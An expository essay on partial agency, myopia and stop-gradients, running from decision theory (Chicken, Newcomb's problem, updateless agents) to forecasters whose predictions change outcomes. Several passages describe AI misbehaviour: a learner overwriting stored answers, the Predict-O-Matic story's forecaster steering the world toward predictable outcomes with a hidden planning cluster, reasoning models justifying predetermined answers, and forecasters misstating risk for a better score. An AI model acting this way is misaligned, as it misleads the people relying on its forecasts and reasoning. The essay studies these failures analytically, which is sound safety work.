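# Partial agency, and reasoning that is changed to fit the answer

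## What partial agency means

Partial agency means pursuing a goal while using only some of the available means of influencing the result. Belief is an everyday example. A woman who thinks her living room is at 18 degrees reads 21 on the thermometer and changes her mind. She could also make her old belief true by opening the window until the room cooled to 18, but people who want true beliefs change the belief instead.

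The size of the gap does not explain this. If b is the temperature she believes the room to be and w is its actual temperature, the mismatch can be measured by (b − w)², which is 9 here. Raising b by three degrees brings the mismatch to zero, but so does lowering w by three degrees, or moving each a degree and a half toward the other. A thermostat set to 18 closes the same gap by changing the room's temperature while its setting stays fixed. So making belief follow fact requires a restriction, separate from the measure of mismatch, on which quantity may change. The *direction of adjustment* is which of two things that ought to match changes to fit the other.

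A *channel of influence* is a way for an agent's choice to affect its score. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and the score is whatever quantity it tries to improve. The woman with the thermometer can reduce the mismatch through two channels, changing her opinion and opening her window. *Partial agency* is optimising a quantity through some channels of influence while leaving other available channels unused. *Full agency* is the idealised case in which the agent uses every available channel. Someone whose window will not open has only one channel, so using only that channel is not partial agency.

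### The two derivatives

A little calculus makes the distinction easier to handle. Let x stand for what the agent chooses, and y(x) for something else that responds to the choice: the behaviour of other people, say, or the conditions the agent will face tomorrow. The score is then f(x, y(x)). The choice enters it twice, once directly and once by way of y, and the rate at which the score changes with x has two parts:

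df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

The term ∂f/∂x is the effect on the score of changing x while y stays fixed. The product is the effect of x through y, calculated as how strongly y responds to x times how strongly the score responds to y. A full agent follows the total derivative, which is the sum of both terms. A partial agent follows only ∂f/∂x and treats y as fixed.

Suppose a grower sells strawberries at a market where the price of a crate is 12 minus the total number of crates on sale. She brings x crates and her rival brings y, so she earns f = x(12 − x − y). The rival hears how many she will bring and replies with the quantity that earns him the most, y = (12 − x)/2. If she treats his quantity as given, she settles on 4 crates. He also brings 4, and she earns 16, the most she can earn against his 4. Her choice is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is the best reply to the conditions it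 brings about.

But she could earn more. At 4 crates ∂f/∂x is zero, while the part that runs through the rival is 2, because each extra crate she brings makes him bring half a crate less, and each crate he holds back is worth 4 to her. If she counted his reaction, she would bring 6 crates, he would cut back to 3, and she would earn 18, which is 2 more than she earns with partial agency. In the living room, using the ignored channel would also have "improved" the score, but nobody would call it a loss to have left the window shut. The formula is the same in both cases, so it can't settle whether the agent ought to use a channel.

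Programmers who train neural networks can impose the partial version by hand. Training changes the numbers inside the network in small steps, in the direction given by the derivative (called the gradient when there are many numbers). A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat one quantity as fixed when calculating the gradient. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson (2023), in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, write it as an operator, ⊥, that returns its input unchanged and has a gradient of zero. They note that no ordinary function does both; the symbol is shorthand for commands in the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. In this notation, a partial agent climbs f(x, ⊥y(x)), while a full agent climbs f(x, y(x)).

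The instruction removes any pull on x towards values that produce a favourable y, but x still affects y. The rival still reacts when the grower changes her order, and her income still depends on what he does. A partial agent can have large effects through the channels it leaves unused, but it does not choose its actions for the sake of those effects.

When y(x) lies in the future, the restriction is often called *myopia*. A myopic agent cares only about the score of the present step or episode (one self-contained run of a task), not about effects on later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "time-limited myopic" only for agents that give later rewards no weight, and treats them as one instance of a broader class. Its standard example is a program that imitates a human. If the program is time-limited myopic, it will never imitate badly now to make the human easier to imitate later.

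### Where the idea came from

The concept took shape in 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss agent theory and AI safety. That August, in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), looked for properties that an overseer could verify by inspecting the inside of a trained model. He considered a model that plans using an internal picture of the world but has preferences about the world itself, not the picture. Such a model has a reason to keep the two in line, "but only in one direction": it will correct the picture to match the world but will not alter the world to match the picture. Hubinger called this a type of stop-gradient, an analogy for which he thanked Scott Garrabrant. He took this example as a sign that agents with stop-gradients might be fairly common, and so not too hard to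 find by training. His main application was a myopic agent, which considers only how best to answer the question in front of it.

Within about six weeks, *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) had grouped these ideas under one heading. Hubinger had been calling the phenomenon "myopia" and Garrabrant "stop-gradients", while Demski called it "directionality". He thought each name suggested a different route to a formal theory. "Stop-gradients" fits game theory, where in a standard equilibrium each player chooses a best strategy while ignoring that the others know it and react. "Myopia" fits repeated versions of the same games, with each player playing as if for a single round. "Directionality" fits belief, where a loss function can measure accuracy but something else must ensure that beliefs are adjusted to fit the world and not the reverse.

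Myopia and directionality are not quite the same. Wei Dai objected in the comments that a perfectly myopic learning system, one that cares only about its error on the current question, could still change the wrong thing to reduce that error. If it were capable enough, it might overwrite the stored correct answer with its own. Demski agreed, saying that directionality implies myopia, while myopia produces a good deal of directionality but doesn't guarantee it.

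His other examples include the reverse of the belief case, an agent that changes the world to suit its values but does not change its values to suit the world. An agent that discounts the future heavily neglects its influence on later rewards. One that updates on what it has learned stops trying to influence the facts it now takes as known, although its general policy may still affect them, for instance through others who predict it. A corrigible agent, which lets people correct it or switch it off, leaves alone the channels of influence that run through its overseers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still uses this vocabulary when it proposes myopic optimisation to close a last "channel for incorrigibility". Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its act would cause, so it considers fewer channels than it would under evidential decision theory, where it also weighs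 what the act would be evidence for.

Demski observed that people who work on these problems tend either to remove barriers to full agency, as when they want agents that can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, or to add them, as when they want an agent to respect its off button. He had mostly favored removing them, because he expected any capable agent to drift towards full agency and any engineered restriction to fail under that pressure. The case of beliefs made him less sure, because there the restriction looks like exactly what one wants, and even a very capable agent seems to need it to function.

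Demski called the resulting puzzle the partial agency paradox. Evolution, markets and machine learning all push towards higher values of some score, so a variant that exploited the neglected channels ought to do better and take over. He tentatively answered that these processes reward partial agency by default. Learning mostly consists of repeating similar tasks with feedback each time, and feedback on one round is a poor guide to effects that appear in another. He knew of no training arrangement that would reward full agency, but he did not conjecture that none exists.

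It is not clear what full agency would be. In the comments, Rohin Shah proposed an procedure that would produce it, which is to simulate the entire history of the universe with the agent in it, compute the score at the end, use the result to improve the agent, and repeat until no improvement remains. The resulting agent would exploit every influence it had, including the influence of its reputation and of other people's predictions about it. Real learners cannot rerun the universe, so they learn from fragments, and effects that fall between the fragments go unrewarded. Shah saw this as the source of partial agency. Demski roughly accepted the picture as an idealisation, but he doubted that the gaps between data points were the whole explanation.

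Shah also doubted that belief belongs on the list. He argued that people want accurate beliefs because they serve other goals, not for their own sake, and he expected the distinction between means and ends to explain the case better than the distinction between partial and full agency. Demski granted that accuracy is a means, but replied that this doesn't explain why we change beliefs to fit reality and not reality to fit beliefs. He seems to be right, since the owner of a thermostat also wants 18 degrees as a means to comfort, yet the thermostat changes the room's temperature to fit the setting.

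### How firm the concept is

Demski did not claim much for his idea. He warned at the top of the post that it contained "very rough intuitions", and near the end he called the concept "probably confused". Some of his own examples made him uneasy. It sounds odd to say that an agent falls short of full agency because it declines to tamper with its own reward, and a myopic agent might simply have an unusual time preference. Demski presented the sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), which collects this post and five others, as an attempt to "disassemble my concept of agency". When a reader complained months later that his posts never clearly defined myopia, he answered that he had been using the word as a "focusing object", a pointer to something he had not yet defined, and that he distrusted all the definitions so far, including his own. He had introduced "partial agency" partly to stop people from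 assuming that he meant one of the better-defined kinds of short-sightedness.

One reader of the post tried to formalise it in a short note using the same two-part score. The note distinguishes two kinds of agent by whether y's response is missing from the agent's choice or from what happens afterwards. Both agents start at some x₀, with y at y(x₀), and take a step δ. The myopic agent picks the step that maximises f(x₀ + δ, y(x₀)), as if y would stay fixed, but y then moves to y(x₀ + δ). The "stop-gradient" agent picks the step that maximises f(x₀ + δ, y(x₀ + δ)), expecting y to respond, but y stays at y(x₀).

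The strawberry market shows how different these mistakes are. Suppose the grower brings 6 crates and her rival brings 3, so her income is 18. If she is myopic, she ignores how he will react and calculates that cutting back to 4.5 crates would earn her 20.25. When she does, he raises his supply to 3.75, and her income falls to about 16.9. Now suppose she is the note's other kind of agent and both growers bring 4 crates, so her income is 16. She goes up to 6, expecting him to cut back and her income to rise to 18, but he stays at 4 and she earns 12. The labels can mislead, because the stop-gradient of machine learning, as Treutlein and Hudson use it, corresponds to the note's *myopic* agent. The calculation treats y as fixed, and y adjusts afterwards.

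The note also suggests that an agent may neglect a channel out of ignorance. If the grower has no idea whether her rival will respond to a bigger order by bringing more or by bringing less, the two possibilities may cancel out in her expectations. The term that runs through y then averages zero, and it is sensible to leave it out. The note's author thought such ignorance was sufficient for myopia but not necessary. It complicates the definition of partial agency, because an agent that cannot tell which direction a channel's effect goes hardly has the channel available, and from outside it may look just like an agent that does not care.

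Myopia can also come in degrees. If each later reward counts for a fraction α of the one before it, the weights are 1, α, α², α³ and so on. When α is one tenth, the reward three steps ahead has a thousandth of the weight of the present one. The agent then behaves almost as if rewards from that point on didn't count, although there is no sharp cutoff.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can reward them when the reasoning and the answer agree, regardless of which one changed to fit the other. We can call this *agreement pressure*. The answer may improve to follow the reasoning, or the reasoning may turn into a justification of a poor answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes this second outcome as generating plausible explanations backwards from predetermined answers.

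## A driver in the game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can either swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both score 0. If only one goes straight, that driver scores 1 and the other scores −1. If both go straight, they crash and each scores −10. The standard solution in game theory treats each driver as a partial agent.

A driver can also leave the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that she goes straight and q the probability that the oncoming driver does. Her average score is then

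f(p, q) = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q − 10pq = p − q − 10pq

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. With q fixed, her score changes with p at the rate 1 − 10q. So she should go straight if he goes straight less than 10% of the time, and swerve if he goes straight more often. At exactly 10%, both choices give her the same average score. If both go straight 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing, and this is the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. Each scores −0.1 on average. The single points won and lost cancel out on average, so the loss comes entirely from crashes, which happen in one meeting out of a hundred.

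### What the equilibrium ignores

Suppose he knows how often she goes straight and plays y(p) in reply. Her equilibrium strategy p* then satisfies

p* = argmax over p of f(p, y(p*))

The strategy p* gives her the highest score when his reply stays fixed at y(p*). His reply depends on her strategy, but she chooses as if it did not, so the solution has to be a fixed point. In *Partial Agency*, Demski found it strange for a player to choose this way if the other players know her strategy and react to it. He remarked that a driver can win at Chicken by going straight more often than is "myopically rational".

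A calculation supports his claim. The other driver's score is q(1 − 10p) − p, so if he knows p, he goes straight when it is below 0.1 and swerves when it is above. Her score is then −1 − 9p below the threshold and p above it. If she goes straight 11% of the time, she scores 0.11 instead of the −0.1 she gets at the equilibrium. If she commits to going straight every time, he always swerves and she scores 1. But a partial agent at the equilibrium has no reason to change p, because ∂f/∂p is zero there.

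The two drivers are still in equilibrium after her commitment. Once she is sure to go straight, his best reply is to swerve, and while he swerves, her best reply is to go straight. Chicken has two equilibria of this kind, in which one driver wins, and she has used his reaction to select the one she prefers. The strawberry grower, by contrast, did move away from equilibrium when she counted her rival's reaction, because her 6 crates were not the best reply to his 3.

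### When both drivers commit

The other driver can reason the same way. If both commit to going straight, they crash and each scores −10, a hundred times the loss at the symmetric equilibrium. Each counted on the other to swerve, but neither can swerve anymore. The strawberry growers would have the same problem if both brought 6 crates, each expecting the other to cut back. The price would fall to zero, so both would earn nothing.

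When both drivers can commit, the choice of whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken, even if each commits only when the other probably hasn't. Suppose each decides in private whether to commit, and the commitments then become visible. An uncommitted driver swerves for a committed one, and two uncommitted drivers play the 10% equilibrium. If the other commits with probability k, committing earns 1 − 11k on average, while holding back earns −k − 0.1(1 − k). The two are equal when k is about 0.109, and each driver then averages about −0.2, compared with −0.1 if neither could commit.

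A driver gains a full point by taking the other driver's reaction into account if he simply reacts to her strategy. But it is unclear what this would mean if he is also counting on her to react, because the best strategy for each depends on the other's reply, and they cannot both go first.

### Newcomb's problem

How clearly her choice influences the other driver depends on how he comes to know her strategy. If he watches her throw her steering wheel out of the window, her influence on him is ordinary cause and effect. But if he is a good judge of character who makes up his mind before she makes up hers, it is much less clear that her choice influences him at all.

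Newcomb's problem isolates this second possibility. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first wrote about it in 1970. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a magazine column by Martin Gardner (1974), includes a later statement by Nozick. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. By the time you choose, the being has already made its prediction and either filled Box 2 or left it empty.

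As in Chicken, the payoff depends on the choice in two ways. For any given contents, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000, but the contents are correlated with the choice. If the being is right with probability r, people who take only Box 2 find the million with probability r, and people who take both boxes find it with probability 1 − r. On average, Box 2 is worth (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 more to people who take it alone. That exceeds $1,000 when r is above 0.5005, as many of Gardner's readers worked out. Of the first 148 who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only Box 2 and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the problem impossible or inconsistent.

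Evidential decision theory supports the 89. An evidential agent asks how well things are likely to go given that it performs an act, so it takes the correlation into account. A causal agent asks what would happen if it performed each act. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) puts this second question at the centre of rational choice. Taking one box would not put a million in it, so a causal agent treats the contents as fixed and takes both.

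Demski classed causal decision theory as the more partial of the two. A causal theorist need not accept that description. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) responded to the taunt that one-boxers have their millions while two-boxers have their thousands. He answered that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. If he is right, a causal agent uses every channel it has for affecting the result, and the evidential agent acts on one that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the principle that a decision should aim "for the good and not just signs of the good".

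An example from Nozick supports this view. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two died young of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also disposes people to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should play baseball to make the bad news less likely, since nothing he does now can change who his father is. So a correlation between a choice and a good outcome is not enough to make a channel of influence.

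It is less certain that the example settles Newcomb's problem. Nozick warned that a clear case cannot decide a hard one, because whatever makes the first clear might also be a reason to decide the two differently. One difference is that the son's reasoning does not affect whether he has the gene, while the being in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by studying how people choose. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought the timing mattered. If the being made its forecast after they had begun to consider the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that it could detect their decision. A causal theorist can agree with this much, since a resolution made before the forecast can cause it. The dispute is about whether anything is left to influence after the forecast.

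Lewis did not think argument would end the dispute. He had hoped both camps could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave the million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. If people believe the announcement, making that choice is excellent evidence of a million, so the choice is also rational by those standards, which is a contradiction. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that anyone has rewarded them for irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

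The disagreement has persisted. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. He held that taking both boxes is rational in a version of the problem where the boxes are transparent, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Partial agency is defined in terms of available channels, so whether a causal agent is partial depends on whether a prediction already made is an available channel, and the two sides disagree about that.

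### Playing against a copy

The same dispute arises in game theory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues trace the Nash equilibrium to the assumptions that an agent stands apart from its environment and that it reasons causally. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies of one AI agent. Whatever the other does, each copy does better by defecting, so Nash reasoning recommends defection. But both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that reasons evidentially expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

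In Chicken, this kind of reasoning reverses the advice to commit. If the oncoming driver is a copy who will adopt the same p, her score is f(p, p) = −10p², which is highest when p is zero. Both drivers then swerve and score 0, compared with −0.1 in the symmetric equilibrium. In both versions she counts the effect of her strategy through the other driver, but she does best to go straight if that driver will give way and to swerve if that driver will mirror her. An instruction to use every channel therefore doesn't help her unless she correctly predicts what the other driver will do.

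Meulemans and colleagues define an "embedded equilibrium" for agents that take such similarities into account. The agents don't have to be perfect copies or read each other's code. Each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, so learning what it tends to do can change its beliefs about similarly built agents.

### Updateless agents

Even an evidential agent ignores at least one channel. Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. It lands heads, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads.

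Both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay because, once they know the coin landed heads, they see only a loss of $100. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. If the agent starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, compared with $100 either way if it refuses.

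That August, Wei Dai proposed what became *updateless decision theory* in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent thinks of itself as a program and asks what would follow if the program returned one output instead of another on a given input. It counts the consequences everywhere the world contains that program or a logically equivalent one, and these can include the predictor's forecast. When the agent sees heads, it still takes the tails case into account, so it pays.

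McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version in which the agent chooses a complete rule before it receives any input. If g is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, the agent calculates

EU(g) = Σ M(g, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over possible courses of events E, U(E) is the value of each, and M(g, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it follows g. It finds the rule with the highest total and then applies it to whatever input arrives.

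An agent can choose among policies without being updateless. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learner that compares candidate policies at every step. It scores each policy by the expected reward in the worst environment the learner still considers possible, and it allows the environment to depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. This lets it account for the effect of being the kind of agent that takes one box. But it revises its beliefs after every observation and treats what it has learned as settled.

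Updatelessness makes the trouble in Chicken worse. An updateless driver may adopt the rule of going straight even when she sees the other driver going straight, because anyone who foresees this will swerve. Two drivers with that rule will crash even though each sees the other going straight. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the approach as exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value as judged by its starting beliefs. However, it predicts that updateless agents will do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they fail to coordinate and partly because they keep judging their options by those beliefs.

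### A learner outside the universe

If each decision theory adds channels to the one before, the series might end in an agent that uses them all. Rohin Shah's comments on *Partial Agency* describe such an agent most clearly, as a learner that replays the whole history of the universe. In Chicken, this learner would try every strategy, see how the other driver responds to each, and settle on going straight if he gives way. It would not stop at the symmetric equilibrium, because the history it replays includes the other driver's beliefs about it.

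The picture is coherent because the learner is outside the universe and everyone else is inside it. There can be only one such learner, because if the oncoming driver also came from a process that replayed history, each process would need the other to finish first.

A learner inside the world has only pieces of history to learn from, and Shah argued that it typically treats them as independent of one another. When players cannot read each other's code, for example, each piece of data is the record of one game. A learner that treats those records as independent can't represent an opponent who changes policy in response to its own, so it plays every game as if it were the only one. Shah also argued, more generally, that no learning process inside the world can be best in every environment, because there could always be an environment that contains a copy of the process, predicts what it will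 choose, and rewards something else.

Demski agreed that full agency is best thought of as an idealised updateless agent that searches for the best policy from outside. But he came to think that independence was irrelevant, since some methods of prediction do not assume it and still do not learn to manipulate their data. Shah replied that he had meant independence only as a particularly clean example. Demski also gave evolution as an example of partial agency. Selection favours a gene that does well in the current population, regardless of how the gene's spread will change that population. The result is a fixed point, as in a Nash equilibrium, rather than the best outcome for the species.

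They disagreed more about how long partial agency would last. Shah thought that a model able to reason would follow the same argument he had, and would move towards full agency if it was really trying to maximise some simple function of the universe's history. Demski claimed only that a process can favour partial agents as long as the rules of the game hold, and conceded that a very intelligent organism might change the rules. He also suggested that even a full agent would need partial optimisation for some of its parts, such as its beliefs, but then doubted this because an ideal updateless agent never updates its beliefs.

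AIXI is a formal counterpart of Shah's outsider. It is an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also studied a version that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this version fails to learn even an environment that only repeats each action back to it. They do not know whether it would ever choose such a sequence itself.

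With several learners, the difficulty becomes circular. To predict a rival, an agent must give some weight to the policy the rival follows. But the rival's best policy depends on its beliefs about the agent. Adding that policy to the agent's hypotheses changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the rival's best policy again. Meulemans and colleagues look for a set of hypotheses that includes the agents that reason with it, and they prove that a suitable predictor exists. Earlier work had reached a similar result for AIXI with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that lets such agents reason about one another. Mutual prediction is therefore coherent, but the oracle version of AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

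### Two limits that may not exist

Demski noted that the limit of no discounting "is not always well-defined". Suppose an agent may press a button once, on a day of its choosing, and gets a reward of 1 − 1/n if it presses on day n. If each day's rewards count for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's, the best day to press is day 4. With a factor of 0.999, it is day 32. As the factor approaches 1, the best day gets later without limit. With no discount at all there is no best day, because waiting one more day always increases the reward, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Shah's learner avoids a discount factor by putting any preference about time into the utility function, but his procedure still computes the score at the end of history, and in this example history may not end.

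Updatelessness has a similar gap when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi in place of the coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. The agent can calculate that it is odd. To remain updateless, the agent has to give weight to a world in which the digit is even, although arithmetic rules that world out. It is not clear what else would be true there, or how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. Dai called logical uncertainty an open problem in 2009, and left that part of his theory to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". *Open problem* poses the problem of finding a computable set of starting beliefs that draws on only a fixed stock of logical facts and still gives reasonable answers about what would follow from each choice. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats the lack of updatelessness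 about computations as an obstacle well beyond the framework it examines.

Even with ordinary coins, an updateless agent can fail to learn. If Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 based on the same toss, the agent keeps paying, because the bargain is still as good by its starting beliefs. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers requiring the agent to eventually update on any particular fact, after which it would stop paying. He does not fully endorse this requirement. He mainly argues that updateless agents can refuse to learn, while the usual claims that updateless decision theory solves decision problems depend on the unstated assumption that the agent has learned what problem it faces. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of the theory would keep their properties over time.

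Cole Wyeth is more sceptical. His *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) reports that updateless decision theorists do not agree on how far back an agent should place its imagined commitments. The strongest version of the theory places them before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the world. If the agent also sets aside what it has since learned about logic, it may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth would let the agent use everything it knows when it makes a commitment. It would then take one box in any Newcomb problem it had foreseen, but would give up any influence it might have had over predictors who made their forecasts before it committed.

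## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

People expect a forecaster to fit its forecasts to the world, but if others act on a forecast, the forecaster can also raise its score by influencing events so that the forecast comes true. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the second post in the *Partial Agency* sequence, is about a forecasting system whose only goal is accuracy and which ends up interfering with the world.

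*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the story's main passages. People trade and vote on the system's answers, so if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. The main character fears that the system will steer people towards whatever is easiest to foresee, and thinks of Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, which would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Another passage is told from the point of view of a cluster of connections inside the machine that has begun to plan. The cluster sometimes distorts the answers for other purposes, but training keeps it because the information it supplies outweighs the errors.

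Real forecasts also change the outcomes they predict, which can make the forecasts more or less accurate. In the summer of 2014, one projection put the Ebola epidemic at 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop it. The figure proved far too high, perhaps partly because it prompted the international response. According to a reader of the same post, the Black–Scholes option pricing formula became more accurate after it was published, because traders' prices moved towards those it gave. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to be self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

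### A bank that may fail

Suppose a widely read forecaster publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail this year. A high number frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, so the true chance of failure is

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The bank has a 20% chance of failing if the forecast is 0 and an 80% chance if the forecast is 1. A forecast p is accurate, counting its own effect, only if it equals the resulting chance of failure q. This happens only at p = 0.5, the fixed point.

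Now let the forecaster's loss be the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

The accurate forecast of 0.5 loses 0.25 on average, more than any other forecast, because a bank that fails half the time is as hard to predict as possible. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each lose only 0.20, although the bank fails one time in five after the first and survives one time in five after the second. Both are wrong by 20 percentage points, but they make the bank's fate more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the error raises it. They also get the same expected score, even though a forecast of 0 leaves the bank fairly safe and a forecast of 1 probably ruins it.

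A learner that treats q as fixed never finds this out. Its derivative of the loss is 2(p − q), so it moves its forecast towards whatever the true chance currently is. If it forecasts 0, the true chance is 0.2. If it then forecasts 0.2, the chance becomes 0.32, and forecasting 0.32 raises it to 0.392. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, where the learner settles. The full derivative has a second term, 0.6(1 − 2p), for the effect of the forecast on the bank, which brings the total to 0.2 − 0.4p. A learner that follows the full derivative moves away from 0.5, reaching 0 if it starts below 0.5 and 1 if it starts above.

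A depositor who wants to know the bank's prospects needs the partial agent's forecast. But the bank would be better off with a forecast of 0, which would give it a 20% chance of failing instead of 50%. An accurate forecast can do more harm than a false one, and restricting the learner to one channel of influence doesn't prevent that.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes the chance is q, and cannot affect it, gets the best average score only by reporting q. Squared error and the logarithmic rule are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein and Hudson (2022) asked what these rules reward when the forecaster's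 belief q depends on its own report p, so that q = f(p).

If there are several fixed points, the scoring rules reward the forecaster for picking an extreme one. Under squared error, an accurate forecast p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. A rule that treats both outcomes alike always favours the most confident fixed point. Other strictly proper rules favour the fixed point that makes one particular outcome most likely, even if the outcome remains very uncertain.

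Having a single fixed point does not solve the problem. Let G(p) be the average score of an accurate forecast p, let g be the slope of G, and let g′ be the slope of g. For smooth functions, any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p)

The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if g is zero there. When g is zero, accurate forecasts score worst at exactly that value. Treutlein and Hudson proved that for a randomly drawn smooth f, under fairly mild assumptions, either condition has probability zero of holding where the error is zero. The bank example meets the second condition, since 0.5 is both the fixed point and the value at which accurate forecasts score worst. But the forecast's influence on the bank is so strong that the solution to the equation is the worst forecast, and the best ones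 lie at the ends of the range.

When the forecast has less influence on the outcome, the forecaster misstates the chance of failure by less. If q = 0.225 + 0.25p, the only accurate forecast is 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.21. A forecast of 0.2 lowers the true chance to 0.275 and the loss to 0.205. The forecaster understates the danger by 7.5 points because the outcome is easier to predict when failure is less likely. Treutlein and Hudson compare this to a trader who already owns many securities that pay out if an event happens. Buying a few more at a loss can be worthwhile if the purchase makes the event likelier, because that raises the value of all the others. One reader saw this as a possible explanation for human overconfidence, because when confidence improves the odds of success, the most rewarding level of confidence is more extreme than the truth.

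The logarithmic rule gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong, so it rules out the worst lies. In the original bank example, the forecasts that score best under this rule are about 0.165 and 0.835, but the true chances are then about 0.30 and 0.70, which is still an error of 13 percentage points. In Treutlein and Hudson's simulations where the forecast had a straight-line effect on the true chance, the largest error under this rule was roughly a fifth of the line's slope, for slopes up to a half.

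They also found that if g(p) = e^(Kp), the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K, so a large enough K makes it arbitrarily small. Guaranteeing an error below one point for the bank would require K = 60. The difference in score between failure and survival would then be more than 10²⁶ times as large at a forecast of 1 as at a forecast of 0. Treutlein and Hudson call such rules "relatively outlandish". The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), adds that the error cannot be made arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes, and that errors in the simulations were often above 5 to 10%.

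### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) had already studied the general problem in machine learning under the name *performative prediction*, in which the choice of a model changes the data that the model will face. They distinguish two properties that coincide when forecasts have no influence. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better after taking effect. It is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better against the chances that this one has produced. With S(p, q) as the expected score, an optimal forecast maximises S(p, f(p)), while a stable one satisfies

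p* = argmax over p of S(p, f(p*))

This equation is the same as the one for the driver in Chicken, except that the bank's chance of failure replaces the other driver's reply. Treutlein and Hudson proved in their follow-up post that the stable forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule are exactly the fixed points. For the bank under squared error, a forecast of 0.5 is stable, and forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal.

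How a training method calculates its updates determines which of these it finds. Suppose a network publishes a forecast and, once the bank has failed or survived, is updated to score better on that outcome. The calculation treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so on average the update follows 2(p − q) without anyone adding a stop-gradient. Under suitable conditions, this kind of learning converges to fixed points. But if the learner instead tries many forecasts at random and records how well each one does, the average loss will be 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.20 for forecasts of 0 and 1, so the learner will choose a false forecast even though the loss function is the same.

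The protection is also easy to remove by accident. An engineer might run many learning algorithms for a long time and keep the one with the best total score. Each total reflects how the algorithm's forecasts changed the world, so this selection favours algorithms that raise their scores by influencing outcomes.

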